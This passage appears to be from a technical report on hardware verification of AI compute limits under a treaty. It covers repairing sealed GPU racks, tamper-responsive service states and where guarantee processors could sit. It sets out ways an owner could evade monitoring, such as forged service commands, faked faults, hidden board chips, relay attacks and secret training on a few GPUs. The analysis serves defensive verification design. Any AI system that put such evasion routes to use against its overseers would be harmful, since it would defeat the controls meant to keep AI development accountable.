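Opening the system for repair also lets inspectors examine the hardware inside. They can dismantle a failed tray with little disruption because it is already out of service, but the owner largely decides which trays "fail" and can make sure those contain nothing suspicious. Inspectors would learn more if they also examined another tray, chosen at random, each time the system was opened.

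### The cost of a one-day repair

Suppose 3.3 per cent of GPUs fail each year and every repair takes one day. An NVL72 then needs about 2.4 repairs a year. If a repair idles only a tray of four, the rack loses 9.5 GPU-days a year, or 0.04 per cent of its capacity. If it idles all 72, the loss is 171 GPU-days, or 0.65 per cent. In general, the share of capacity lost is

*r* × *U* × *d* / 365,

where *r* is the share of GPUs that fail in a year, *U* is the number of GPUs each repair idles and *d* is the length of the repair in days.

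At a site with 100,000 GPUs, about nine repairs would be under way on an average day. These repairs would idle about 36 GPUs if technicians could work on single trays and about 650 if every repair stopped a rack. At $4 million per rack, those 650 GPUs are worth about $36 million.

A loss of 0.65 per cent is tolerable, so how long the rack waits for a repair matters more than how many GPUs the repair idles. If a rack stood idle for a week before inspectors arrived, each repair would take eight days and the loss would rise to 5.2 per cent. An owner would do better to leave the rack running without the failed tray until a scheduled visit. With visits every three months, a failed tray would wait about six and a half weeks on average. The rack would lose about 2.1 per cent of its capacity, including the wait and a one-day stop at each visit when it needed a repair. If the other three GPUs in the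 tray could keep working, the loss would fall to 0.9 per cent.

Repairs also leave gaps in the record. An owner who secretly ran racks that were supposedly open for repair would have the equivalent of 650 unmonitored GPUs year-round. The verifier therefore needs evidence that a rack under repair is off, such as power meter readings or a report from a witness who stays until the door closes.

### Replacing a tray in a sealed rack

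A procedure for replacing one tray could combine Petrie and Aarne's design with current service practice. It would begin with a record of the fault. According to *Compute tray problems*, Lenovo's support staff already ask for a faulty tray's inventory, event log and sensor readings. But the owner runs the management controller that supplies this data, and could fake a fault as a pretext for opening the rack. The guarantee processor should therefore run its own test of the tray and sign the result. The verifier can also compare fault rates between sites and ask about any site where trays fail unusually often.

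Next, both parties authorise the opening. Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee's rules change only if enough stakeholders on a fixed list approved, and different kinds of change could need different approvers. The same mechanism could approve a repair. The approval should name the rack and tray, expire within hours and work only once. Before the door opens, the rack stops its jobs, and the guarantee processor signs its final operation counts and sends them out. It does this first because nobody can rely on what it records from then until the repair is over.

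The next step is to erase or revoke the old tray's keys. A dead tray may be unable to erase them or to confirm that it has. Revoking a key means telling every other device to stop accepting it, which works whatever state the tray is in. If a governance system hands out the public keys, it can revoke one centrally. If each device keeps its own table, someone has to update every table, and a device that misses the update will still trust the old tray. In a rack that encrypts its internal links, the removed GPUs may also hold session keys from the 68 that remain, so those 68 should generate new ones.

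The inspector has to verify both the identity and the origin of the new tray. The tray can sign a fresh random number with a key that the manufacturer has certified, which shows that the signature comes from a genuine GPU. That GPU could still be somewhere else, a relay attack that Nertney and Gilson list among their open problems, so the inspector should connect directly to the tray while it has no other connections. A valid signature also doesn't rule out an extra chip on the circuit board. Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* includes a gas pressure check, but this tests the cooling system and would not reveal altered electronics.

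A verifier could reduce this risk by choosing the replacement at random from a guarded stock of spares. The owner then couldn't be sure of getting an altered tray into a particular rack, and inspectors could take a few of the other spares away to dismantle. Lenovo recommends keeping spares equal to 2 per cent of an order. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, that would be about 500 compute trays containing 2,000 working GPUs, so the stock would need guarding in any case.

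Once the tray is in place, the inspector searches the open rack, counts the tools, closes the door and fits new seals. If the enclosure includes a physically unclonable function (PUF), the PUF must also be enrolled again. Enrolment is the initial measurement from which the device derives its secret key. Panels and contacts never return to exactly the same position, so opening and closing the door may destroy the old key even without tampering. The rack measures the enclosure again, derives a new key and requests certification from the verifier. Any data that has to survive must be encrypted under another key before the door opens.

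During enrolment, the device records whatever it measures as normal. If somebody has drilled a hole or left a transmitter inside, the new key will incorporate the change and the enclosure will never detect it, so the search has to come before enrolment. A designer could also give each panel its own PUF. Then only the door would need enrolling again, and an unexpected change in another panel would still count as evidence of tampering.

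The whole rack then has to attest again, because the technician could have reached any part of it. In a GB300 rack, that means 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 switch chips, plus the network adapters. NVIDIA's management software, Mission Control, already has separate workflows for trays and switches after a replacement, and a rack-wide attestation could be added to them. Attestation would reveal changed firmware, but only the search can find a tap on the backplane.

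The last step is to account for the removed tray, which usually contains three working GPUs. At a failure rate of 3.3 per cent, a site with 100,000 GPUs would remove about 3,300 trays a year, containing some 9,900 working GPUs. An owner who kept these trays could build a large unmonitored cluster within a year. Lenovo's tag and tamper label are a start, but they serve the warranty process. A verifier would want to match each tray's serial number on arrival at the depot and to know what happened to every GPU afterwards. Under a treaty, the parties would also have to agree on a depot, because a government might refuse to send an American manufacturer trays that had held the government's models.

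### The service state

A tamper-responsive enclosure that reacted to every opening would destroy a $4 million rack whenever someone tried to replace one GPU. The enclosure therefore needs a service state in which authorised people can open it without triggering the response. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading sensors through the enclosure so that each can trigger the response independently. The service command would have to disarm all of them, which creates the single point of failure that the separate sensors were meant to avoid.

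If the enclosure uses a destructive electrical discharge or a reactive material, technicians also need a reliable way to disarm it for their safety.

An attacker who can issue the service command does not need to defeat the sensors. An attacker who steals the signing keys, bribes the people who hold them or finds a flaw in the software that checks approvals could open every rack of the same design, while a physical attack has to succeed on each rack separately.

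To limit the damage from a forged service command, the enclosure should erase its signing keys and lock the accelerators before it disarms anything. The accelerators should stay locked until the rack has passed its checks. An intruder who forged a command would then get locked hardware and no valid signature. But the lock has to withstand someone with unlimited access to the open rack, without the wall that was supposed to protect it.

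The service state may be the weakest part of the design for an agreement that has to bind a government after it withdraws. If the owner can enter it alone, a departing government can disarm its racks and remove the destructive mechanism. If the other side has to approve each repair, it can refuse, and the owner's machines will slowly wear out. Issuing approvals in advance doesn't solve this, because a site with 100,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks would need about 3,300 repairs a year but has fewer than 1,400 racks. A departing government could use one year's approvals to open every rack twice.

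Coolant leaks also need a repair procedure that doesn't depend on waiting for an inspector. Sensors report leaks at each tray's cold plate and at the manifold. One example in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* shows a manifold alarm that clears after 101 seconds. If an alarm were enough to justify opening the door, the owner could set one off deliberately. Valves and power switches outside the wall would let staff stop a leak without opening the rack. If they still had to open it, that could count as a breach, and the enclosure would erase its keys and need a full inspection.

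A system is much easier to repair if its enclosure only records tampering. Nothing inside needs to be disarmed, and an unauthorised opening damages the owner's credibility rather than the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators frequently send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any that stop sending it. A rack under repair would also stop sending the signal, so the verifier would need to check that it stopped and resumed at the approved times.

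### Certified security modules and nuclear seals

FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, lets a module have a maintenance role for people who repair or diagnose it. The module must erase its unprotected secret keys when someone enters this role and again when they leave it. The first erasure keeps existing secrets from the technician, and the second removes any keys the technician introduced or saw during the work. A sealed rack could follow the same rule and start with new keys after each repair.

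The comparison fails because the standard protects a module's secrets on behalf of its owner, whose staff can reload the keys once the module is back in service. In treaty verification, the owner is the suspect, and erasing keys does nothing about a chip the owner has added to a circuit board. A treaty also depends on a continuous record, which an erasure could destroy unless the rack had already sent out a signed copy. FIPS certification covers a module's design and does not show that a particular unit is sound after a repair.

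Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison, because they also guard against cheating by the owner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seals containers and equipment at nuclear sites. When an operator needs access, an inspector can check the seal, remove it, watch the work and attach a new seal with a different identity. Inspectors take some types of seal back to headquarters, where specialists compare them with images made before use. Some electronic seals record every opening and closing, so an operator can open them by agreement and inspectors can read the log later. The agency may also combine seals with cameras, so that it still has evidence if one fails.

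Electronic seals with a log would suit a rack that needs two or three repairs a year, because an inspector would not have to attend each one. But the log records only when the door was open, so cameras would have to record what the technician did. Petrie and Aarne point out that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

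The larger difference is in how inspectors recover from a broken seal. If the IAEA loses track of a container of nuclear material, its inspectors can often weigh and measure the contents again and compare the result with the accounts. No comparable measurement shows that 72 GPUs, their switches and thousands of cables are unaltered. Identity keys make the GPUs easier to count than uranium, but a GPU with a hidden modification can still have the right serial number and a valid key. After an unexplained opening, the verifier may have to choose between dismantling much of the rack and no longer relying on it.

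## Where the secure processor would sit

The guarantee processor has to produce the record that seals and supervised repairs protect. It can attest only to what it can observe, and only if it and the path to what it observes are inside the boundary. If it reads a rack's power use from a meter outside the boundary, the owner can alter the meter, so the processor's signature proves what the meter reported but not how much power the rack drew.

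Like data on an authenticated cable, a reading can safely cross an open room if a protected device signs it at the source, but that device still needs an enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a guarantee component placed on the data path so that everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it. An interlock can stop the accelerator by withholding data. It can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so the interlock's designers need less help from the chipmaker. But it must keep up with the traffic, which is heavier closer to the chip. In an H100, the memory carries more than 20 times as much data as the link to the wider network.

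### Seven possible positions

| Position | What it can observe | What it can stop | General way around it | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | One chip's instructions, memory and links | Any work on the chip | A firmware flaw or a hidden change in manufacture | Only as firmware from the chipmaker |
| Memory stack | One chip's weights and intermediate results | Access to that memory | Work that fits in the chip's own small memory | No |
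| Network card | Scale-out traffic, and GPU memory if the GPU allows it | Scale-out traffic | NVLink, or false answers to memory reads | Yes |
| Management module | Power, temperature and firmware versions | Power to the tray | False sensor readings | Yes, fairly easily |
| Scale-up switch tray | NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs | Exchanges between GPUs | Work on a single GPU, or the scale-out network | Only with NVIDIA's help |
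| Rack controller | Traffic and power crossing the rack's wall | The whole rack | An unmonitored connection through the wall | Probably |
| Device at the pod's edge | Traffic leaving the pod | Traffic leaving the pod | A hidden link, or work that stays inside | Yes |

A processor on the accelerator's die can observe the accelerator most closely. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small programmable cores on each GPU. Some of them run the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. New firmware could therefore add guarantees to existing GPUs, but only NVIDIA can sign it, and outsiders would struggle to check what it did inside a proprietary chip. In a future GPU, NVIDIA could give the guarantee processor its own block with an open design. The factory would make this block with the rest of the chip, so nobody could divert a GPU before it had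 one.

A processor in the memory stack could take snapshots of a model's weights and recheck randomly chosen calculations. All the leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, so one design might serve several of them. But today's memory stacks have little or no programmable logic, though Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to make AI calculations more efficient.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside group to start. Operators can already use another company's card, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. Amazon also uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. A network card can read GPU memory without going through the CPU, but a sophisticated owner might alter the components between the card and the GPU so that they return false data. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked direct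 reads by other companies' devices. Unless NVIDIA changes this, an owner may have to choose between encrypting a GPU's work and letting an independent processor check it.

The management module handles a server's start-up, monitoring and security. In many newer servers it is a plug-in card that follows a standard called DC-SCM, so a guarantee version would be relatively easy to fit. NVIDIA's card has the standard electrical connections but is slightly smaller. The module already measures power. Either the module or a card in one of the eight drive slots in an NVL72 tray could perhaps read GPU memory over PCIe. But neither is on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

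The switch trays are the only place outside the GPUs from which a processor could watch the NVLink traffic. Each tray in a Vera Rubin rack has four switch chips and a management module, and NVIDIA says the tray already reports detailed measurements of its links. These measurements might show which GPUs exchanged data, and how much, without anyone decrypting the traffic. A guarantee processor in each tray could use them to confirm that two jobs in the same rack had stayed separate.

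Observing the edge of a pod requires much simpler equipment. Cankaya would monitor only the network that carries requests, answers and files, not the faster networks between accelerators. Those faster networks are expensive to tap and sensitive to delay, and the arrays of numbers they carry mean little by themselves. His taps have fixed circuits and cannot run new programs, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

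### The rack as one large accelerator

The network cards in an NVL72 and a guarantee processor at the rack's edge both have access to what the GPUs exchange with other racks, but not to what the 72 GPUs exchange with each other over NVLink. From either position, the rack is in effect one large accelerator with many network ports.

Claims about total work survive. The simplest comes from a clock. At the announced 4-bit training speed of 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for each Rubin GPU, a rack can perform at most

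72 × 3.5 × 10¹⁶ × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ operations a day.

The rack would need about 460 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, which Petrie and Aarne use as an example of a limit. A secure processor could therefore rule out a breach by a single isolated rack for more than a year using only the number of GPUs and how long they had been on. Power measurements or the GPUs' own operation counters would give a closer estimate, but the counters are only as trustworthy as the GPUs.

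Claims about data entering and leaving also still hold, and they are needed because an owner could otherwise evade the limit by training a model up to it, saving the model, and loading it again as "new" data for another run. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock hash incoming data and accept large amounts only if an auditor had inspected the data or had recorded the same hash some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

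The rack-edge processor cannot distinguish one GPU's work from another's. If 36 GPUs train one model and 36 train another, it cannot determine which GPUs contributed to which result, so it has to count the work of all 72 toward each model. This doubles both counts and could put a permitted model over the limit. The owner could avoid this by running one job at a time and switching the rack off between jobs to clear its memory, or by adding guarantee processors to the switch trays.

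The processor could also miss work that never leaves the rack. An owner might use 60 GPUs to serve customers and the other 12 to train a small model in secret. But those 12 could perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at full speed, and the owner would have to send data through the interlocks to combine their work with that of GPUs in other racks. Missing work inside a single rack is therefore tolerable for a rule about very large training runs, but a serious weakness for a rule about small models or about how people use finished ones.

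The timed memory checks that Cankaya suggests have a similar limit. He expects one device per NVLink network to cost far less than the hardware it monitors. That device might show that the data was somewhere in the rack, but probably not which GPU held it.

### Processing load and traffic at the rack's edge

To confirm that an accelerator did the work its owner declared, a guarantee processor can repeat a random sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing blocks that they count on a Blackwell chip. One processor doing this for a whole rack would need

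72 × 1/192 = 0.375

of a Blackwell GPU. At up to 1,200 watts per GPU, that implies a chip drawing about 450 watts if it is equally efficient. A Rubin GPU has 224 blocks, so the share falls to 72/224, or 0.32 of a GPU. But Rubin's announced training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, so the processor would have to do about three times as much arithmetic.

A chip that powerful is not the small, auditable processor that the proposal calls for. Cankaya gets around this by separating the checking from the heavy computation. A small trusted processor sends the inputs of a calculation to a fast but untrusted machine, without revealing the answer that the owner has claimed, and then compares the two answers. Because the fast machine has not seen the claimed answer, it cannot copy it and has to do the calculation. One of the rack's GPUs could serve as the fast machine, taking up 1.4 per cent of the rack's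 capacity, provided that it had no NVLink connection through which another GPU could send it the answer.

The processor can reduce its load further by checking matrix multiplications, which make up most AI work, instead of repeating them. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, Freivalds' algorithm picks a random vector *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. The algorithm is designed for exact numbers, but AI chips round their results, so the processor would have to allow small differences, and an owner might hide something within that allowance.

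The number of checks depends on what the verifier wants to catch. If 1 per cent of all the results in a rack are false, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the false results are only 1 per cent of one GPU's output, the same chance takes about 21,600 checks across the rack, which is as many as 300 checks on each of its 72 GPUs. A central processor therefore saves work only if the verifier can ignore small-scale cheating.

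Getting the data is the harder problem for a rack-edge processor, because the matrices it needs to check mostly stay inside the trays. It would need a connection to the memory of all 72 GPUs and a wall around the rack to protect that connection.

The processor would also have to record what it observed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing one accelerator's work would take about 10 kilobytes a second, if it runs ten GPU programs a second and each takes a kilobyte to describe. That would be about 62 GB a day for a rack and 8.3 TB a day for a TPU pod of 9,600 chips. The estimate looks low, since the program that Asad and Grunseid tested sent a GPU about 181 commands for each step of text generation. But AI work is very repetitive, so the record should compress well.

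Traffic is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Modern network cards can encrypt about 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), a convenient unit for comparing machines. The table counts traffic in one direction. It applies the Blackwell share of 1/192 to the wafers and TPUs, which is only a rough guide because their designs differ so much from Blackwell's.

| Machine | Computing power to recheck work | Traffic at the edge | Interlocks of 800 Gb/s |
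|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 0.375 of a GPU | 64.8 Tb/s | 81 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 0.32 of a GPU | 129.6 Tb/s | 162 |
| Cerebras CS-4 rack | 0.016 of a wafer | 7.2 Tb/s | 9 |
| TPU 8t pod | 50 TPUs | About 3,360 Tb/s | About 4,200 |

No single device could act as the interlock for a Vera Rubin rack. Of the 162 units, 144 are for the scale-out network and 18 are for the BlueField cards, which handle storage and outside traffic. The natural solution is to let the network cards encrypt the data while a guarantee processor controls their keys. The cards would then be part of the guarantee, so they would have to be inside the wall, and the verifier would need a reason to trust their encryption circuits. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler interlock of this kind, which reads data from a buffer as it passes but does not encrypt it. With one 800 Gb/s connection to those buffers, a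 central processor could examine about 0.6 per cent of the rack's outgoing traffic.

### The ports of a wafer-scale system

A wafer-scale system is much easier to monitor at its edge. All the data entering or leaving a CS-4 wafer could pass through three 800 Gb/s interlocks, and two would be enough for a CS-3. Each wafer could therefore have its own guarantee processor, with the interlocks between the wafer's control electronics and the fibres. During weight streaming, the wafer needs a constant supply of weights from outside, so an interlock could halt training within moments by blocking its ports.

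The same dependence means that the whole model passes through the interlock, but the interlock doesn't control where the model is stored. When the wafer runs a finished model, the weights are simple to check because they don't change. The guarantee processor could store a hash of each block of weights and check the block against it each time the block arrived. For a trillion-parameter model of 2 TB, divided into blocks of 1 MB, the hashes would take about 64 MB.

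Training is harder to check because the external memory system, MemoryX, updates the weights at every step. A hash can show that the weights changed, but not whether MemoryX updated them correctly. The guarantee processor could follow a random sample of, for example, a million weights. It would record the gradients the wafer sends out for those weights, calculate what the new values should be, and compare these with the values MemoryX sends back. Common training methods also use running averages of past gradients, which the processor would need to store, but for a million weights these would fit in about 8 MB.

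This check would quickly catch an owner who swapped in a different model, but it would almost certainly miss small alterations. If the owner changed 1,000 weights out of a trillion, the sample would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of them. The check also fails when several wafers train a model together, because each interlock has access only to its own wafer's contribution to the combined change. The SwarmX and MemoryX servers would then need guarantee processors as well as enclosures.

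### Hosts, security chips and optical switches in a TPU pod

In a TPU pod, the evidence is spread among several kinds of equipment. The host processors send programs and training data to the TPUs. A guarantee processor between a host and its TPUs could inspect both the programs and the data, and could stop the TPUs by blocking new instructions. Petrie and Aarne note that TPUs support a fairly small set of operations, mainly arithmetic on large arrays. The owner could therefore declare each operation in a standard form, and the guarantee processor could rerun a sample of the operations to check the declarations.

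It would not see the results that TPUs pass directly to their neighbours. Software on the host would also be a poor place for the guarantee, since the owner runs the host and the host's operating system is large and complex. A separate card would be safer, and could be retrofitted if the servers have room for one. With four TPUs per host, as in Google's earlier pods, an 8t pod would need 2,400 cards.

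A security chip on the board is easier to protect but can monitor much less. It can verify that the board is genuine and started with approved firmware, and it may be able to prevent the board from starting. It cannot monitor what the TPUs compute once they are running, so an owner could train a forbidden model on genuine boards with approved firmware without the chip detecting it.

The controller that sets the mirrors in the optical switches receives none of the data, but it has a record of which racks can work together. To enforce a limit of 1,024 chips, for example, it could block any connection that would join more than 16 of the 64-chip racks. This control is strong and needs very little equipment. A guarantee processor could also sign a log of every change. However, the log would record only the positions that the controller ordered, so it would miss a fibre moved by hand or a change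 to the electronics that drive the mirrors. A verifier could detect such tampering by comparing the log with signed records from the TPUs.

The owner could also connect two groups of 1,024 chips through Virgo, the network between pods, without moving the mirrors. Neither the switch controller nor the board's security chip would detect this. Verifying the size of a training run therefore requires both the controller's log and interlocks on the scale-out network. Verifying the content of the run requires evidence from the hosts.

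### One processor per rack or one per tray

An NVL72 could have a guarantee processor in each of its 18 compute trays or a central one for the whole rack. Suppose each processor has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and the GPUs it monitors have to stop when it does. A central processor would have a 1 per cent chance of stopping all 72 GPUs. With one processor per tray, the chance that at least one fails is about 17 per cent, but each failure stops only four GPUs. Both designs lose an average of 0.72 GPUs a year.

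Backups are cheaper for a central processor. A rack that has three processors at its edge and needs only two of them would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of losing two in a year. This assumes the processors fail independently, but a software fault could disable all three at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest using processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result, which would help against faults and hidden backdoors.

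Voting works only among processors that observe the same thing. If 12 of the 18 tray processors sign a statement about the rack, their signatures provide no evidence about the other six trays. A total for the rack needs a report from every tray, or the verifier has to assume that any tray that doesn't report ran at full speed. Each such tray would add as much as 5.6 per cent of the rack's capacity to the total. A quorum of tray processors is more useful for decisions that don't depend on what each processor can observe, such as whether to accept a new rule or admit a replacement tray.

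The voting rule should also depend on what the vote decides. Cankaya's rule that the owner's, the verifier's and a third party's computers must all agree works for releasing evidence, because a disagreement holds back a statement but does not stop the owner's work. But if every processor had to agree before the rack could run, any party could use its own processor to shut the rack down. A two-thirds majority would prevent this, although the owner and the third party could then outvote the verifier. Each deliberate disagreement can also leak one bit of information, so Cankaya would have the parties agree on a limit.

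One key per rack is easier to manage than one per tray, but it is more valuable to steal. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,400 rack keys or 25,000 tray keys. An attacker who extracted a rack key could forge records for 72 GPUs, while a tray key would cover only four. The designer could split the rack's signing key among its three processors so that any two of them together could produce a signature, but none could alone. A thief would then have to break into two processors of different makes.

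The mechanism that destroys keys or disables chips after a break-in need not be in the same place as the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues would keep the two separate so that nobody can trigger the mechanism remotely. Each tray could therefore have its own sensors and response even if the rack had only one guarantee processor. If that processor controlled the response, a flaw in its software might let an attacker destroy 72 GPUs at once.

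Replacing a tray is simpler with a central guarantee processor, because the rack's record stays where it is and the processor only has to update its list of parts. If each tray has its own processor, the key and counters leave with the tray, so the tray has to send a signed final count before it is removed. If the tray is too badly damaged to do so, the verifier has to rely on the tray's last report and assume the worst about the time since. The central design is more vulnerable to a failure of the guarantee processor itself, which without a backup leaves a gap in the record for the whole rack rather than for the four GPUs on one tray.

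Rivals could audit either arrangement by inspecting random samples. The sample size they need hardly depends on the total number of units, so auditing 25,000 processors need not take much more work than auditing 1,400. But if three parties each provided a processor for every tray, they would have to make 75,000 for the site, compared with about 4,200 for three per rack. The processors at the edge could also be larger and use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne think these may be easier to inspect because their structure is uniform, and engineers can vary the layout so that a backdoor built into the chip is less likely to work.

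For an NVL72, combining the two arrangements is probably best. Processors in the trays' network cards would observe and control the traffic, while three processors from different parties at the rack's edge would add up the reports and sign the result. This works whether the rack or the individual trays are sealed. A wafer-scale system has so few ports that one group of processors per wafer could do both jobs.

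### Existing roots of trust

Most data-centre machines already have a root of trust, a small circuit that checks firmware before it runs, holds the device's identity key and signs attestations. Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source designs for a root of trust. Caliptra is built into a larger data-centre chip, while OpenTitan can also be a separate chip. Google developed Titan, a separate security chip, for its servers. NVIDIA's equivalent is the Platform Security Controller, which NVIDIA describes as the embedded security engine in some of its devices.

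None of these is yet a guarantee processor, mainly because they check a machine's identity and firmware but not the work it does. A root of trust can show that a GPU started with genuine firmware, but it does not count operations, follow data from one accelerator to another or recheck calculations, and it is far too slow to sit on a GPU's data path. It also doesn't normally have room for months of records, though these could go on an ordinary drive if the root of trust kept a hash of them to reveal any changes.

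Another difference is who controls updates. The manufacturer usually decides which firmware a root of trust will accept, but a guarantee processor under a treaty would need signatures from several parties. It might also need to stop the accelerator if the owner refused an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with licences that expire and that name the oldest software version allowed. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, a licence might last three months. Open designs such as OpenTitan could support such rules, but somebody would have to add them.

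The BlueField-4 card in each Vera Rubin compute tray is, on paper, the closest commercial hardware. According to NVIDIA, it has 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, can encrypt 800 Gb/s, and works independently of the tray's main CPUs. NVIDIA promotes it as a single trusted control point for companies that build AI infrastructure, but in treaty verification those companies are the ones under suspicion. The card is also proprietary, far more complex than an auditor would like, and unable to observe NVLink traffic.

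Petrie and Aarne estimate that studying how existing network cards could serve as guarantee processors would take 2 to 4 person-years, and that designing an open processor block, perhaps starting from OpenTitan, would take 10 to 40. The block would need its own clock and random number generator, protection against voltage attacks, and enough speed to run the checks. Its developers would still need substantial help from NVIDIA or the data centre operators to put it in a network card and install that card in large data centres.
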